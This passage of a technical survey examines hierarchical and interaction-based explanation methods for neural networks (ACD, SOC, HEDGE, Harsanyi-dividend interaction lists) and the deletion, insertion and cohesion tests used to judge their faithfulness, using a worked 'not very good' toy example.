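# Testing whether hierarchical and interaction-based explanations of neural networks are faithful and useful to people

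## What hierarchical and interaction-based explanations claim

Hierarchical and interaction-based explanations are two ways to account for a single prediction of a neural network. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a prediction through layers of arithmetic that do not show a person the reasons for the prediction. The most common remedy is attribution, which scores each feature of the input by how much it contributed. A feature is one unit of the input that an experimenter can keep or hide, such as a word, an image patch or a table column. Hierarchical and interaction-based methods also score groups of features. For a sentence, a hierarchical explanation is a tree in which words join into phrases and phrases into the whole sentence, with an attribution at every node. An interaction-based explanation lists combinations of features, each with the effect that appears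 only when all its features are present together.

Hierarchical and interaction-based explanations were developed for much the same reason. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) point out that the most popular attribution methods consider features only one at a time, although much of the accuracy of modern networks comes from features acting together. They define an interaction as any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome, and their simplest example is the phrase "not good".

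### Where word scores go wrong

A slightly longer phrase, "not very good", shows the trouble better. Suppose a model scores text for positive sentiment, and an experimenter runs it on every subset of the three words. The experimenter hides the other words by masking, which means replacing a feature with a neutral stand-in, called its baseline value. Say the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

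- no words: 0
- "not": −1
- "very": 0
- "good": 2
- "not very": −1
- "not good": −2
- "very good": 3
- "not very good": −3

Scoring each word on its own gives −1, 0 and 2, which add up to +1, while the model's output is −3. Another way is to remove each word from the full phrase and record the change. Removing "not" moves the score from −3 to 3, so "not" gets −6. Likewise, "very" gets −1 and "good" gets −2. With this method, "good" looks negative, and the three scores add up to −9.

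*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the same failure with "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the text less negative, so the word gets a negative score. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) reports this failure in real restaurant and shop reviews. A simple word-counting model rates "favorite" as strongly positive, but the existing methods compared in the paper rated it neutral or highly negative in "used to be my favorite".

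The removal score correctly describes the model, because taking "good" out of this phrase does make the output less negative. But a single score per word combines the word's effect by itself with its effect alongside other words, and in a phrase with a negation those two effects have opposite signs.

### Phrase trees

A phrase tree scores "good" and "very good" separately. To build one, a method must score phrases and decide which ones to show.

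Murdoch and colleagues designed a scoring method, contextual decomposition, for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence word by word and carries a running state. For a phrase the user picks, the method splits every quantity inside the network into two parts: β, which comes solely from the phrase, and γ, which involves anything else. Where the network multiplies two quantities, the product (β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) expands into four terms. The method credits β₁β₂ to the phrase and puts the other three terms into γ, including the cross terms, in which phrase and context interact. Biases, the constant terms in the network, need a separate rule. The β at the last layer gives the phrase's score. In "used to be my favorite", the method gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one.

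The non-linear function inside each unit is hard to decompose because a function of β + γ does not split neatly into a function of β plus a function of γ. Murdoch and colleagues averaged each part's contribution over the possible orders of adding the parts. With two parts, β's contribution is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, extended the method to image networks and changed this rule. For the common ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into zero, they credit the phrase with the unit's output on β alone and give the remainder to γ. If a unit receives 2 from the phrase and −3 from everything else, its output is 0. The newer rule gives the phrase 2 and the rest −2, while the averaging rule gives the phrase 1 and the rest −1. Both pairs add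 up to the true output, so the sum cannot show which division is right. Singh and colleagues report that they made the change because an extension of the older rules performed poorly on deep image networks, but this does not prove that the new rule assigns credit correctly. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) treats contextual decomposition as an approximation and lists the allocation of credit between a phrase and its interactions with the context as a separate source of error.

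Singh and colleagues then used these scores to grow a tree. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), works from the bottom up:

1. Score every single feature.
2. Move the top-scoring groups into the tree.
3. Extend each of those groups by one neighbour, an adjacent word in text or an adjacent pixel or patch in an image.
4. Rank each extended group by its gain, meaning its score minus the score of the group it grew from.
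5. Repeat, for text until the method has selected all the words.

Their opening illustration uses the phrase "not very good". If the invented scores stand in for contextual decomposition scores, "good" enters the tree first, with a score of 2. Adding "very" raises the score to 3, so "very good" enters as a strongly positive phrase. Adding "not" then changes the score to −3. A reader first sees "very" act as an intensifier, then "not" act as a negation. The trees are specific to a class, so the same rule would start from "not" if the tree were built for negative sentiment.

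Jin and colleagues object to the phrase scores on which the tree is built. They want a phrase's score to be non-additive, meaning that it can differ from the sum of its words' scores, and independent of context. If the tree is to show what "not" does to "very good", the score of "very good" should not already reflect "not". Contextual decomposition is mathematically not context-independent, because the γ of the particular sentence enters the calculation of β through the averaging rule or, in ACD, through the division of the biases.

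Their own remedy, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), treats the model as a black box. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", the algorithm:

1. replaces the words around "very" with alternatives drawn from a language model, a program trained to supply likely words;
2. records the model's output with "very" in place and again with "very" masked by padding;
3. takes the difference, and averages it over many sampled contexts.

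Jin and colleagues mostly drew 20 samples and let up to ten neighbouring words vary. If no words vary, SOC reduces to the plain removal score, which was −2 for "good" in the example above. When "not very" is replaced by a range of other openings, most of which do not negate, the score for "good" should be positive. A related algorithm, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), applies the same averaging inside the network, at each non-linear step. Neither algorithm produces a tree. For movie reviews, Jin and colleagues applied the scores to grammatical parse trees that came with the data, and where no tree existed they used the clustering procedure from ACD.

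Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes their approach a global explanation, one that reveals a model's average behaviour. A SOC score for "good" therefore largely describes how the word affects the model's output across many plausible sentences. Whether that still counts as explaining a single prediction is open to dispute, since the network never processed those other sentences when it made the prediction.

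Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, go the other way and cut the sentence from the top down. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and looks for the point where the two sides interact least. For two neighbouring spans a and b (a span is a run of adjacent words treated as one unit), the interaction is

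v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither),

where v is the model's probability for the label it predicted. HEDGE computes this with different subsets of the other spans present and takes a weighted average. Because the number of subsets doubles with every extra span, Chen and colleagues consider only the nearest neighbours, two of them in their experiments. The algorithm cuts at the weakest point, then searches all the resulting spans for the next weakest, and continues until only single words remain.

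The predicted label is negative, so the signs of the invented scores are reversed. A cut between "not" and "very good" would then break an interaction of 5, and a cut between "not very" and "good" would break one of 4. HEDGE's rule therefore makes the second cut, and its tree has a node for "not very" but none for "very good". The tree in Singh and colleagues' illustration has a node for "very good" instead. Two sensible rules thus give different accounts of how the phrase fits together from the same scores.

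HEDGE computes each span's attribution more simply, as the model's output for the predicted label on that span alone minus its highest output for any other label. Chen and colleagues prefer cutting to merging because errors in the interaction scores are larger when the sentence is divided into many parts. Merging starts with many parts and carries its early errors into later steps, while cutting starts with few. They illustrate this with a single example, "a waste of good performance", where merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step, while cutting isolated "waste of good" midway.

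In all of these trees, a node on text is a run of adjacent words, so in "not very good", no node can contain "not" and "good" without also containing "very".

### Interaction lists

Interaction lists drop that restriction and score every subset of features, adjacent or not. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (deep neural networks), took the formula from cooperative game theory, where it measures what a coalition of players earns beyond the earnings of its smaller coalitions. It is called the Harsanyi dividend. For a set S of features,

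I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T), summed over every subset T of S.

Here v(x_T) is the model's output when the features in T keep their values and all others take their baseline values, and |S| is the number of features in S, called the order of the interaction. The alternating signs subtract the effects already attributed to smaller subsets. For the pair "not" and "good", the sum is −2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −3, so the two words together score 3 lower than the sum of their separate effects.

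| Words kept | Model's score | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 |
| not, very | −1 | 0 |
| not, good | −2 | −3 |
| very, good | 3 | 1 |
| not, very, good | −3 | −2 |

The dividends add up to −3, the model's output for the whole phrase. The largest belongs to "not" and "good", the pair that no phrase tree can display. The dividends for the single words and the pairs add up to −1, so the −2 in the last row is the part of the output that only the full trio accounts for.

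The table also shows how reducing interactions to word scores can hide a word's role. The Shapley value, a widely used attribution, divides each dividend equally among its members, a result that Ren and colleagues credit to Harsanyi. The score for "good" is its own 2, minus half of 3, plus half of 1, minus a third of 2, or about 0.33. "Not" scores about −3.17 and "very" about −0.17. Someone who saw only the 0.33 would think "good" was nearly irrelevant, although it takes part in four of the five non-zero effects.

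Researchers in this area call such interactions "symbolic" in the narrow sense that each one is a logical AND over named features. The effect I(S) enters the sum only when all the features in S are present, and masking any of them removes it. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, give the example of "green hand", where the two words jointly push a model towards the meaning "beginner". The label does not imply that the network contains symbols or rules, or that a combination matches any idea a person has.

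AND interactions describe some dependencies poorly. In a review that contains "boring and disappointing", either word may be enough to make the text negative. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore add OR interactions, whose effect is present unless all their members are masked. Suppose that each of the two words alone scores −2 and both together also score −2. An OR list needs only one entry of −2, while an AND list needs −2, −2 and a correction of +2. For a real model, they divide the output into an AND part and an OR part, and search for the division that minimizes the total size of all the effects, which tends to leave a short list. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) uses the same division.

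The list grows quickly because n features have 2^n subsets. Three words give eight, and twenty give more than a million, which is too many for anyone to read. The proposal is therefore to keep only the salient interactions, those whose effect exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest effect on that input, and to discard the rest as noise. In their paper on symbolic concepts, Li and Zhang set the fraction at 5%. All five non-zero rows of the table would exceed that threshold. The proposal depends on nearly all subsets of a large input having effects close to zero, unlike in this toy example.

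Every number in the table also depends on the choice of baseline values. Li and Zhang used the average of each feature for tables and some image data, zero for the pixels of handwritten digits, and the centre of the whole object for three-dimensional point clouds. Text methods such as HEDGE usually insert a padding token. Replacing "very" with "slightly" instead of a blank could change half of the eight scores, and most of the dividends with them. Ren and colleagues call the best choice of baseline an open problem, and they adjust the baselines within a small range to shorten the list. The sum stays exact for any baseline, but the length of the list then depends on their choice of baselines as well as on the network.

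### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation can be good in at least three ways, and researchers often confuse them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish them for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. Usefulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg call utility, is whether a person does a task better with the explanation than without it.

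Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness do not guarantee one another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, so the highlights are useful, yet they reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. The danger lies in explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending and believes the explanation that comes with it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats pursuing plausibility for its own sake as an ethical problem, because an explanation can convince people whether or not it is faithful.

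*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) suggests, based on several language tasks, that a method could be both faithful and plausible, contrary to many researchers' assumption that the two trade off against each other. It judged plausibility against explanations written by GPT-4, a language model used as an expert, so the result concerns agreement with GPT-4 more directly than agreement with people.

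The claims of faithfulness made for interaction lists are much stronger than those made for phrase trees. For phrase trees, Chen and colleagues say that their explanations are faithful because removing the words HEDGE ranks highest changes the prediction a good deal, and Singh and colleagues say that ACD finds the groups the network has learned to treat as predictive. For interaction lists, Ren and colleagues proved that the complete set of dividends reproduces the model's output on every masked version of an input, and they conclude that the list encodes the same logic as the network.

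That conclusion also requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Anyone who rejects this assumption can accept the proof and still deny that the network works by adding up ANDs. We can compute either column of the table above from the other for any eight model outputs, so an exact sum cannot show whether the network works this way. Li and Zhang themselves acknowledge that the dividend might be only a mathematical transformation with no meaningful concept behind it. Evidence that a few interactions suffice, and that the same ones recur elsewhere, could support the claim that the network does add up ANDs. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) formally states the first of these conditions, sparsity, as inference that a small number of interactions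 can represent with a provably low error.

The positions reverse on plausibility, where advocates of hierarchical explanations claim more. They point out that a phrase tree resembles the way a reader already parses a sentence. Jin and colleagues also compare their phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, agreement between the two is evidence only of plausibility, since a model may have learned to read the phrase in a way no person would. Li and Zhang describe interactions only as "partially aligned with human intuition".

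Singh and colleagues claim that ACD helps people pick the more accurate of two models and trust a model's outputs more, and Jin and colleagues also claim gains in trust. Picking the more accurate model is a task with a right answer, but greater trust is a benefit only if the model deserves it, and a persuasive tree could also raise trust in a bad model. Interaction lists are said to be useful mainly because they are short. In their technical note on AND and OR interactions, Li and Zhang ask that an explanation be concise enough for people to understand, and they try to achieve this by making the effects sparse. The number of interactions is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether a person who is told that "not", "very" and "good" jointly contribute −2 can use that information.

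## Deletion and insertion tests for words and phrases

Chen and colleagues rely mainly on deletion tests to support their claim that HEDGE is faithful. In a deletion test, an experimenter masks the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's output falls. If the output hardly falls, the prediction did not depend on those features and the ranking was poor. In an insertion test, the experimenter masks everything, restores the top-ranked features and records how much of the output returns. Neither test needs a human judge, so researchers can run both on thousands of inputs.

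### The measures

Let p(x) be the model's probability for the label it predicted on the full input x, and let R be the features that an explanation selects. Two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone).

Comprehensiveness is a deletion measure, and higher is better. Sufficiency is an insertion measure of how much of the output R fails to restore, so lower is better. Both can be negative. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models and treats negative comprehensiveness as a sign that the attributions may be unfaithful, since removing the supposedly important features has made the model more confident.

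The result depends on how many features R contains, so researchers often average over several sizes. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, averaged over 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) goes further and covers every size. The experimenter removes all N features one at a time, in ranked order, and averages the fall:

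AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [p(x) − p(x without the top i features)], for i from 1 to N.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines AOPC this way. Chen and colleagues use the same name for a single point on the curve. They delete the top k% of words from every text and average the resulting drop across texts, which is comprehensiveness at one deletion size.

Their other measure, log-odds, replaces the top words with padding and averages log[p(masked x) / p(x)] over the texts, so lower is better. Despite the name, it uses a ratio of probabilities, not odds. The logarithm gives extra weight to probabilities that fall close to zero. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 0.80 to the AOPC sum and −2.2 to the log-odds sum, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.01 adds 0.89 and −4.5.

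### Disagreement over three words

The "not very good" example shows how deletion and insertion can conflict. The model predicts a negative label, so the invented scores change sign and the full phrase scores 3.

| Words selected | Fall when deleted | Score when inserted alone |
|---|---|---|
| not | 6 | 1 |
| very | 1 | 0 |
| good | 2 | −2 |
| not, very | 5 | 1 |
| not, good | 3 | 2 |
| very, good | 2 | −3 |

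Deleting "not" from "not very good" leaves "very good", a strongly positive phrase, so the negative score falls by 6. Deleting "not good" leaves only "very", which is neutral, so the score falls by 3. A deletion test therefore ranks "not" above "not good". An insertion test ranks "not good" higher, because it scores 2 when inserted alone and "not" scores 1.

The same conflict can arise in other examples. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, and that evaluators have to justify their choice of measure. Methods that produce phrase trees differ in what their explanations claim. HEDGE scores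 a span by running the model on that span alone, so insertion is the natural test of its scores, although Chen and colleagues tested it by deletion. Jin and colleagues' SOC scores a phrase by the average effect of removing it, so deletion suits it better.

### HEDGE under deletion

They used three networks: an LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN) and BERT, a pretrained language model that they adapted to the task. The texts were single sentences from movie reviews (the SST dataset) and full-length reviews (IMDB). The rival methods included leave-one-out, which is the plain removal score; LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many masked copies of the text; and SampleShapley, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. The AOPC scores with 20% of the words deleted were as follows:

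| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |

HEDGE came first in every column and on log-odds. Its lead over the runner-up is less than 0.02 everywhere except for BERT on IMDB, where it is 0.056. Chen and colleagues estimate that SampleShapley takes 200 times as much computation as HEDGE.

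The ranking of methods below first place depends on the measure. For BERT on SST, leave-one-out ranks second of seven methods by AOPC but sixth by log-odds.

These results say very little about trees. To compare HEDGE with methods that score single words, Chen and colleagues took the words from the bottom level of the tree, where every word stands alone. HEDGE's score for a word there is the model's output on that word by itself, which doesn't depend on where the algorithm made its cuts. A tree with random cuts would have produced the same table. The experiment supports HEDGE's scoring rule for single words and leaves its phrases untested. (A separate measure, the cohesion-score, does concern phrases.)

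Leave-one-out also beat HEDGE when the experimenters deleted only a few words. Chen and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out picks single keywords by the same criterion that the test applies. They are surely right when the test removes only one word and does so in the same way as the method did. No ranking can then beat leave-one-out, because it chooses the word whose removal lowers the output most.

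Scores in the table should not be compared across models. HEDGE scores higher on the LSTM (0.783 on IMDB) than on BERT (0.411), but this does not show that it explains the LSTM better. Edin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two small models of four features each. The AND model adds 0.7 to its output if features 1 and 2 are both present and 0.3 if features 3 and 4 are both present. The OR model adds the same amounts if either member of a pair is present. Removing feature 1 immediately lowers the AND model's output by 0.7 but leaves the OR model's output unchanged, because feature 2 is still present. The best possible comprehensiveness, averaged over all steps, is 0.925 for the AND model and only 0.6 for the OR model, so even a perfect explanation of the OR model gets a lower score.

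Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable score on the same dataset averaged 0.3 for one real network and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could reach. Finding those values exactly means trying every ordering, so they use an approximate search for longer texts. They also list eleven published studies that compared raw AOPC scores across models.

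### Groups with gaps

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, used a deletion test on groups of words. They mainly object to the rule that every node in a tree must be a run of adjacent words. They accept that the rule suits human reading habits, but argue that it loses interactions between distant words. Part of their argument is that BERT and most other modern language models are transformers, which relate all the words of a text to one another in parallel, so grouping only adjacent words does not match the computation. This shows that a transformer can combine distant words, but not how often it does.

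Their examples are more persuasive. In natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, one prediction depended on "available" in one sentence together with "has a" in the other. In a review sentence that praises a band's courage under repression, "courage" and "is inspiring" belong together, although six words separate them.

Ju and colleagues start with single words and repeatedly merge the two groups that interact most, wherever they stand. They take any existing attribution method A and measure how much each group's score changes when the other group is absent:

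interaction(g, h) = |A(g) − A(g, with h absent)| + |A(h) − A(h, with g absent)|.

With leave-one-out as A, "not" scores 6 in the phrase "not very good" and 1 when "good" is removed, a change of 5. "Good" scores 2 in the full phrase and −3 when "not" is removed, also a change of 5. Adding the two changes gives an interaction of 10. The same calculation gives 4 for "not" and "very", and 2 for "very" and "good". The method therefore merges "not" and "good" first, which a phrase tree cannot do because the two words are not adjacent.

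They tested versions built on leave-one-out and on LIME, using BERT models for SST-2 (the two-label version of SST) and MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Because the masking method can change the outcome, they ran every test both with padding and with deletion. The table gives the average drop in predicted probability, in percentage points, after removing 20% of the words.

| Method | SST-2, padding | SST-2, deletion | MNLI, padding | MNLI, deletion |
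|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 43.3 | 42.0 | 65.8 | 68.2 |
| LIME | 56.6 | 55.8 | 79.3 | 78.9 |
| ACD | 38.3 | 39.0 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| HEDGE | 46.7 | 44.1 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Free grouping, leave-one-out | 59.0 | 56.3 | 78.5 | 76.8 |
| Free grouping, LIME | 62.4 | 61.9 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

Free grouping improved on both methods it was built on, under both kinds of masking. Ju and colleagues also ran the leave-one-out version with merges restricted to neighbouring words. This restricted version beat single-word scores but consistently did worse than the unrestricted version on both datasets. The comparison is the best evidence in the paper against the contiguity rule, because only that rule differed between the two versions.

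The table also casts doubt on one of Chen and colleagues' conclusions. They reported 0.134 for LIME on BERT and SST, and inferred that LIME cannot fully interpret such a deep network. Ju and colleagues got 55.8 points, or 0.558, from the same method on the same kind of model and data, well above HEDGE. They gave LIME an advantage by taking the best of ten runs. But LIME also scored higher than HEDGE, 49.7 to 44.1, in an earlier version of their paper, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022). HEDGE's large lead over LIME on BERT probably came from how Chen and colleagues ran LIME.

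Free grouping has its own advantages in this test. In the LIME version, scores from different levels of the hierarchy are not comparable, so Ju and colleagues evaluated each level separately and reported the best. They allowed plain LIME ten runs for this reason. Someone reading the explanation would not know which level scored best. In the leave-one-out version, a group's score is the fall in probability when the group is removed, which is also what AOPC measures. The method therefore tries many groups and ranks them by nearly the same quantity as the test, and its inventors acknowledge that AOPC tends to favour methods based on erasure.

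Hase and colleagues drew random subsets of words, computed the test measure for each and kept the best subset. With the same computing budget, this random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. They recommend using a better search to produce explanations. This is legitimate if an explanation is meant to be the set of words with the largest effect, but a high score is then weak evidence that the groups of words reflect how the network combines the words in a sentence.

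### Pixels

For images, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, look for sets of pixels that act together. Their method proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects.
2. In a region, start from the pixel that scores highest under Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for single features.
3. Compute second derivatives, which show how much one pixel's influence on the output changes as another pixel changes, and add the pixels that interact strongly with the starting pixel.
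4. Continue from the new pixels until the set reaches its limit (2,000 pixels for everyday photographs from ImageNet, 3,000 for bird photographs from CUB), then move to another region, up to five sets in all.
5. Score each set by sampling its subsets and adding up how strongly the output responds to each.

The paper connects the last step to the Harsanyi dividend, but its formula adds the subsets' scores without the dividend's alternating signs, so a set's score includes the effects of its smaller subsets.

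Mehrotra and colleagues rejected the standard insertion and deletion tests for creating artificial-looking images unlike the training data. They used ROAD, a variant that also removes the most important pixels first but fills the holes with noisy estimates instead of a blank colour. They report the area over the resulting curve, where higher is better. H-Sets always scored higher than the five other methods across four networks, with 0.26 to 0.38 on ImageNet and 0.60 to 0.65 on CUB. It led the runner-up by 0.01 to 0.05.

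An additional comparison in the appendix weakens this result. DeepLift, a method that scores pixels one by one, reached 0.431 on the VGG network and 0.425 on DenseNet for ImageNet, compared with 0.34 and 0.38 for H-Sets. When Mehrotra and colleagues started H-Sets from random pixels, its scores on CUB fell to 0.50, 0.49 and 0.52 for three of the four networks, below the 0.61, 0.61 and 0.60 of Integrated Gradients alone. Part of H-Sets' success therefore comes from the single-pixel method used to choose its starting pixels.

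The method merges its sets into one map of pixel scores, and ROAD removes pixels in the order of that map. So, as with HEDGE, the test doesn't evaluate the groups as units. Enlarging the sets made little difference on one ImageNet network, where sets of 250 pixels scored 0.42 and sets of 2,000 scored 0.37.

H-Sets looked much less faithful on a second measure, which masks random groups of pixels and correlates their average attribution with the change in output. Its correlation was below 0.13 in seven of eight settings, and Archipelago, an older interaction method, did better on DenseNet for both datasets.

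### Longer spans remove more words

If an experimenter compares the top phrase of one explanation with the top word of another, the phrase may score better merely because deleting it removes more words. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness rises with the fraction of words removed, while sufficiency falls as the retained part grows. Longer phrases therefore tend to score better on both measures. Single sentences can be exceptions. In "not very good", deleting "not" lowers the score by 6, while deleting all three words lowers it by only 3. But an average over thousands of texts will mostly follow the pattern.

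The usual response is to fix the number of words. Ju and colleagues set a word budget and go through the groups from the highest score down, adding each group that fits in the remaining budget and skipping any that doesn't. This makes the word counts fair, but it leaves long groups out of the test. In a 20-word sentence, a 10% budget is two words and a 20% budget is four, so neither budget can include a five-word phrase, however high it ranks. The 2022 version instead divided a group's score equally among its words and, when a group was too large, picked words from it one by one. That rule includes long groups, but only by breaking them up. Free grouping beat the other hierarchical methods under both rules.

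Another solution, used in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is to count the distinct words in the top-ranked spans for each input and give word-level explanations the same number of words. The paper also includes a baseline of randomly chosen words, matched to the average count. Its measures record only whether the predicted label changes, not how much the probability changes.

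*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), which also controls for the number of words, found that explanations made of interacting spans did better on sufficiency, while explanations made of single words did consistently better on comprehensiveness. Similarly, in the toy example, "not good" does better on insertion and "not" does better on deletion, but that comparison doesn't control for the number of words, since "not good" is two of the three words and "not" is only one. The framework flattens each pair of interacting spans into a plain set of words before the test, so the result reflects which words were chosen, not whether the spans interact.

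### Masked text is unfamiliar text

The other main objection, which applies to both words and phrases, is that masking creates out-of-distribution inputs. A network trained on ordinary sentences has rarely or never processed one full of padding, so its output may reflect how unusual the input is. Critics often argue that nobody can tell whether the output fell because masking removed information or because it produced an unusual input.

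Hase and colleagues think this version of the objection is too weak because, for a single trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the output. They object instead that a model's output on odd inputs depends on accidental factors. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then explains it by replacing each word with the model's mask token. Every explanation then depends on the output for the mask token alone, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. The starting weights and training settings largely determine that output. People expect an explanation to tell them what the model learned from data, so they will misread these explanations.

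One study compared five ways to remove words by removing the same random words each time and measuring the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when the words were replaced with the mask token or the network's attention to them was switched off. Setting the words' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Deleting the words, as the AOPC tests above do, lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than switching off attention for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

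Averaging over likely replacements from a language model was regularly more than ten points less accurate than the best approach, even though it should produce the most natural text. SOC uses a similar idea for the surrounding words. But accuracy is only a proxy for familiarity. A language model may fill a gap with a word that reverses the sentiment, and accuracy would then fall even though the text is natural.

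Hase and colleagues prefer to address this problem by training the model on masked text. For each training input, they add a copy with most of its words randomly masked and the label unchanged. The model then learns to estimate how likely each label is given only the visible words, as deletion tests require. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points.

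It also changed the explanation scores. For explanations found by random search, comprehensiveness dropped on every dataset, by up to 24 points. On SNLI, another inference dataset, LIME rose from seventh to fourth of eight methods on sufficiency. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore inflate the scores and change which method appears best.

Unfamiliarity with masked text does not explain every strange score. On one dataset, the best search method selected at most half of each document's words, and BERT was about 21 points more confident on these than on the whole document. After training on masked text, BERT was still about 20 points more confident.

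Retraining helps only when the evaluator controls the training. It produces a different model from the one already in use, and Hase and colleagues do not claim to remove the influence of random starting weights completely. *Noiser* (2025) uses gentler masking that requires no retraining. It randomly masks parts of each word's vector, in proportion to the word's importance, instead of removing whole words. Its stated purpose is to test the full range of importance scores, not only the top few. Partly masked vectors don't occur in training either, so it's unclear how much this helps with the objection. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the strict position that perturbation methods fail a basic condition of faithfulness because their baseline lies outside the training distribution.

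### A fair curve for phrases

A deletion curve that really tested phrases would have to deal with both length and masking. One workable procedure, which combines controls from the studies above, is this:

1. Take the highest-ranked phrase and count its distinct words.
2. Remove it and record the fall.
3. Remove the same number of top-ranked single words, and then many random spans of the same length from the same sentence.
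4. Continue down the ranking, without counting a word twice when phrases overlap, until half of the sentence is gone.
5. Repeat everything by insertion, and again with a second way of masking.

The random spans used as controls for a phrase should be consecutive words, because removing four scattered words can damage four different phrases, while removing four consecutive words leaves the text on either side intact. If the group being tested has gaps, the random groups should have gaps of the same size.

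A baseline of this kind can change the conclusion. In the toy example, deleting "not good" lowers the score by 3, which is less than the average drop of 3.3 from deleting two of the three words. Inserting the pair gives a score of 2, compared with an average of 0 for two-word insertions. A report on "not good" should state that it is worse than a random pair by deletion and much better by insertion.

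Ju and colleagues ran something close to a random control when they merged groups at random and scored them as usual. On MNLI, the random groups gave almost no improvement over single words. On the shorter SST-2 sentences, they did slightly better than single words, and Ju and colleagues suggest this is because a random group in a short text has a fair chance of containing a meaningful combination. To show that it can find meaningful phrases, a method tested on short sentences therefore has to beat random phrases, not just single words.

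## Tests of whether a phrase works as a unit

A deletion test removes words, so it cannot separate the effect of a phrase from the effects of its words. To test HEDGE's phrases, Chen and colleagues introduced the cohesion-score, which keeps every word and changes only the order. If a network processes "waste of good" as a unit, scattering those three words through the sentence should lower the network's confidence in its prediction.

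### The cohesion-score

The procedure for each text is as follows:

1. Take the span that the explanation scores highest.
2. Lift its words out and leave the rest of the text in order.
3. Put the words back one at a time, each at a random position.
4. Run the model on the scrambled text and record the fall in the probability of the label it originally predicted.
5. Repeat this 100 times and average the falls.

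The final score is the average over all texts:

cohesion-score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/Q) · Σ_q [p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ scrambled for the q-th time)],

where N is the number of texts and Q is 100. Higher is better.

In "a waste of good performance", HEDGE's top span is "waste of good", which leaves "a performance". The first word can go back in three places, the second in four and the third in five, so there are 60 equally likely results. One is "good a performance waste of" and another is "a good waste of performance". Suppose the model gives the original a probability of 0.90 of being negative, and gives these two 0.60 and 0.84. The falls are 0.30 and 0.06, with an average of 0.18. (The probabilities are invented.)

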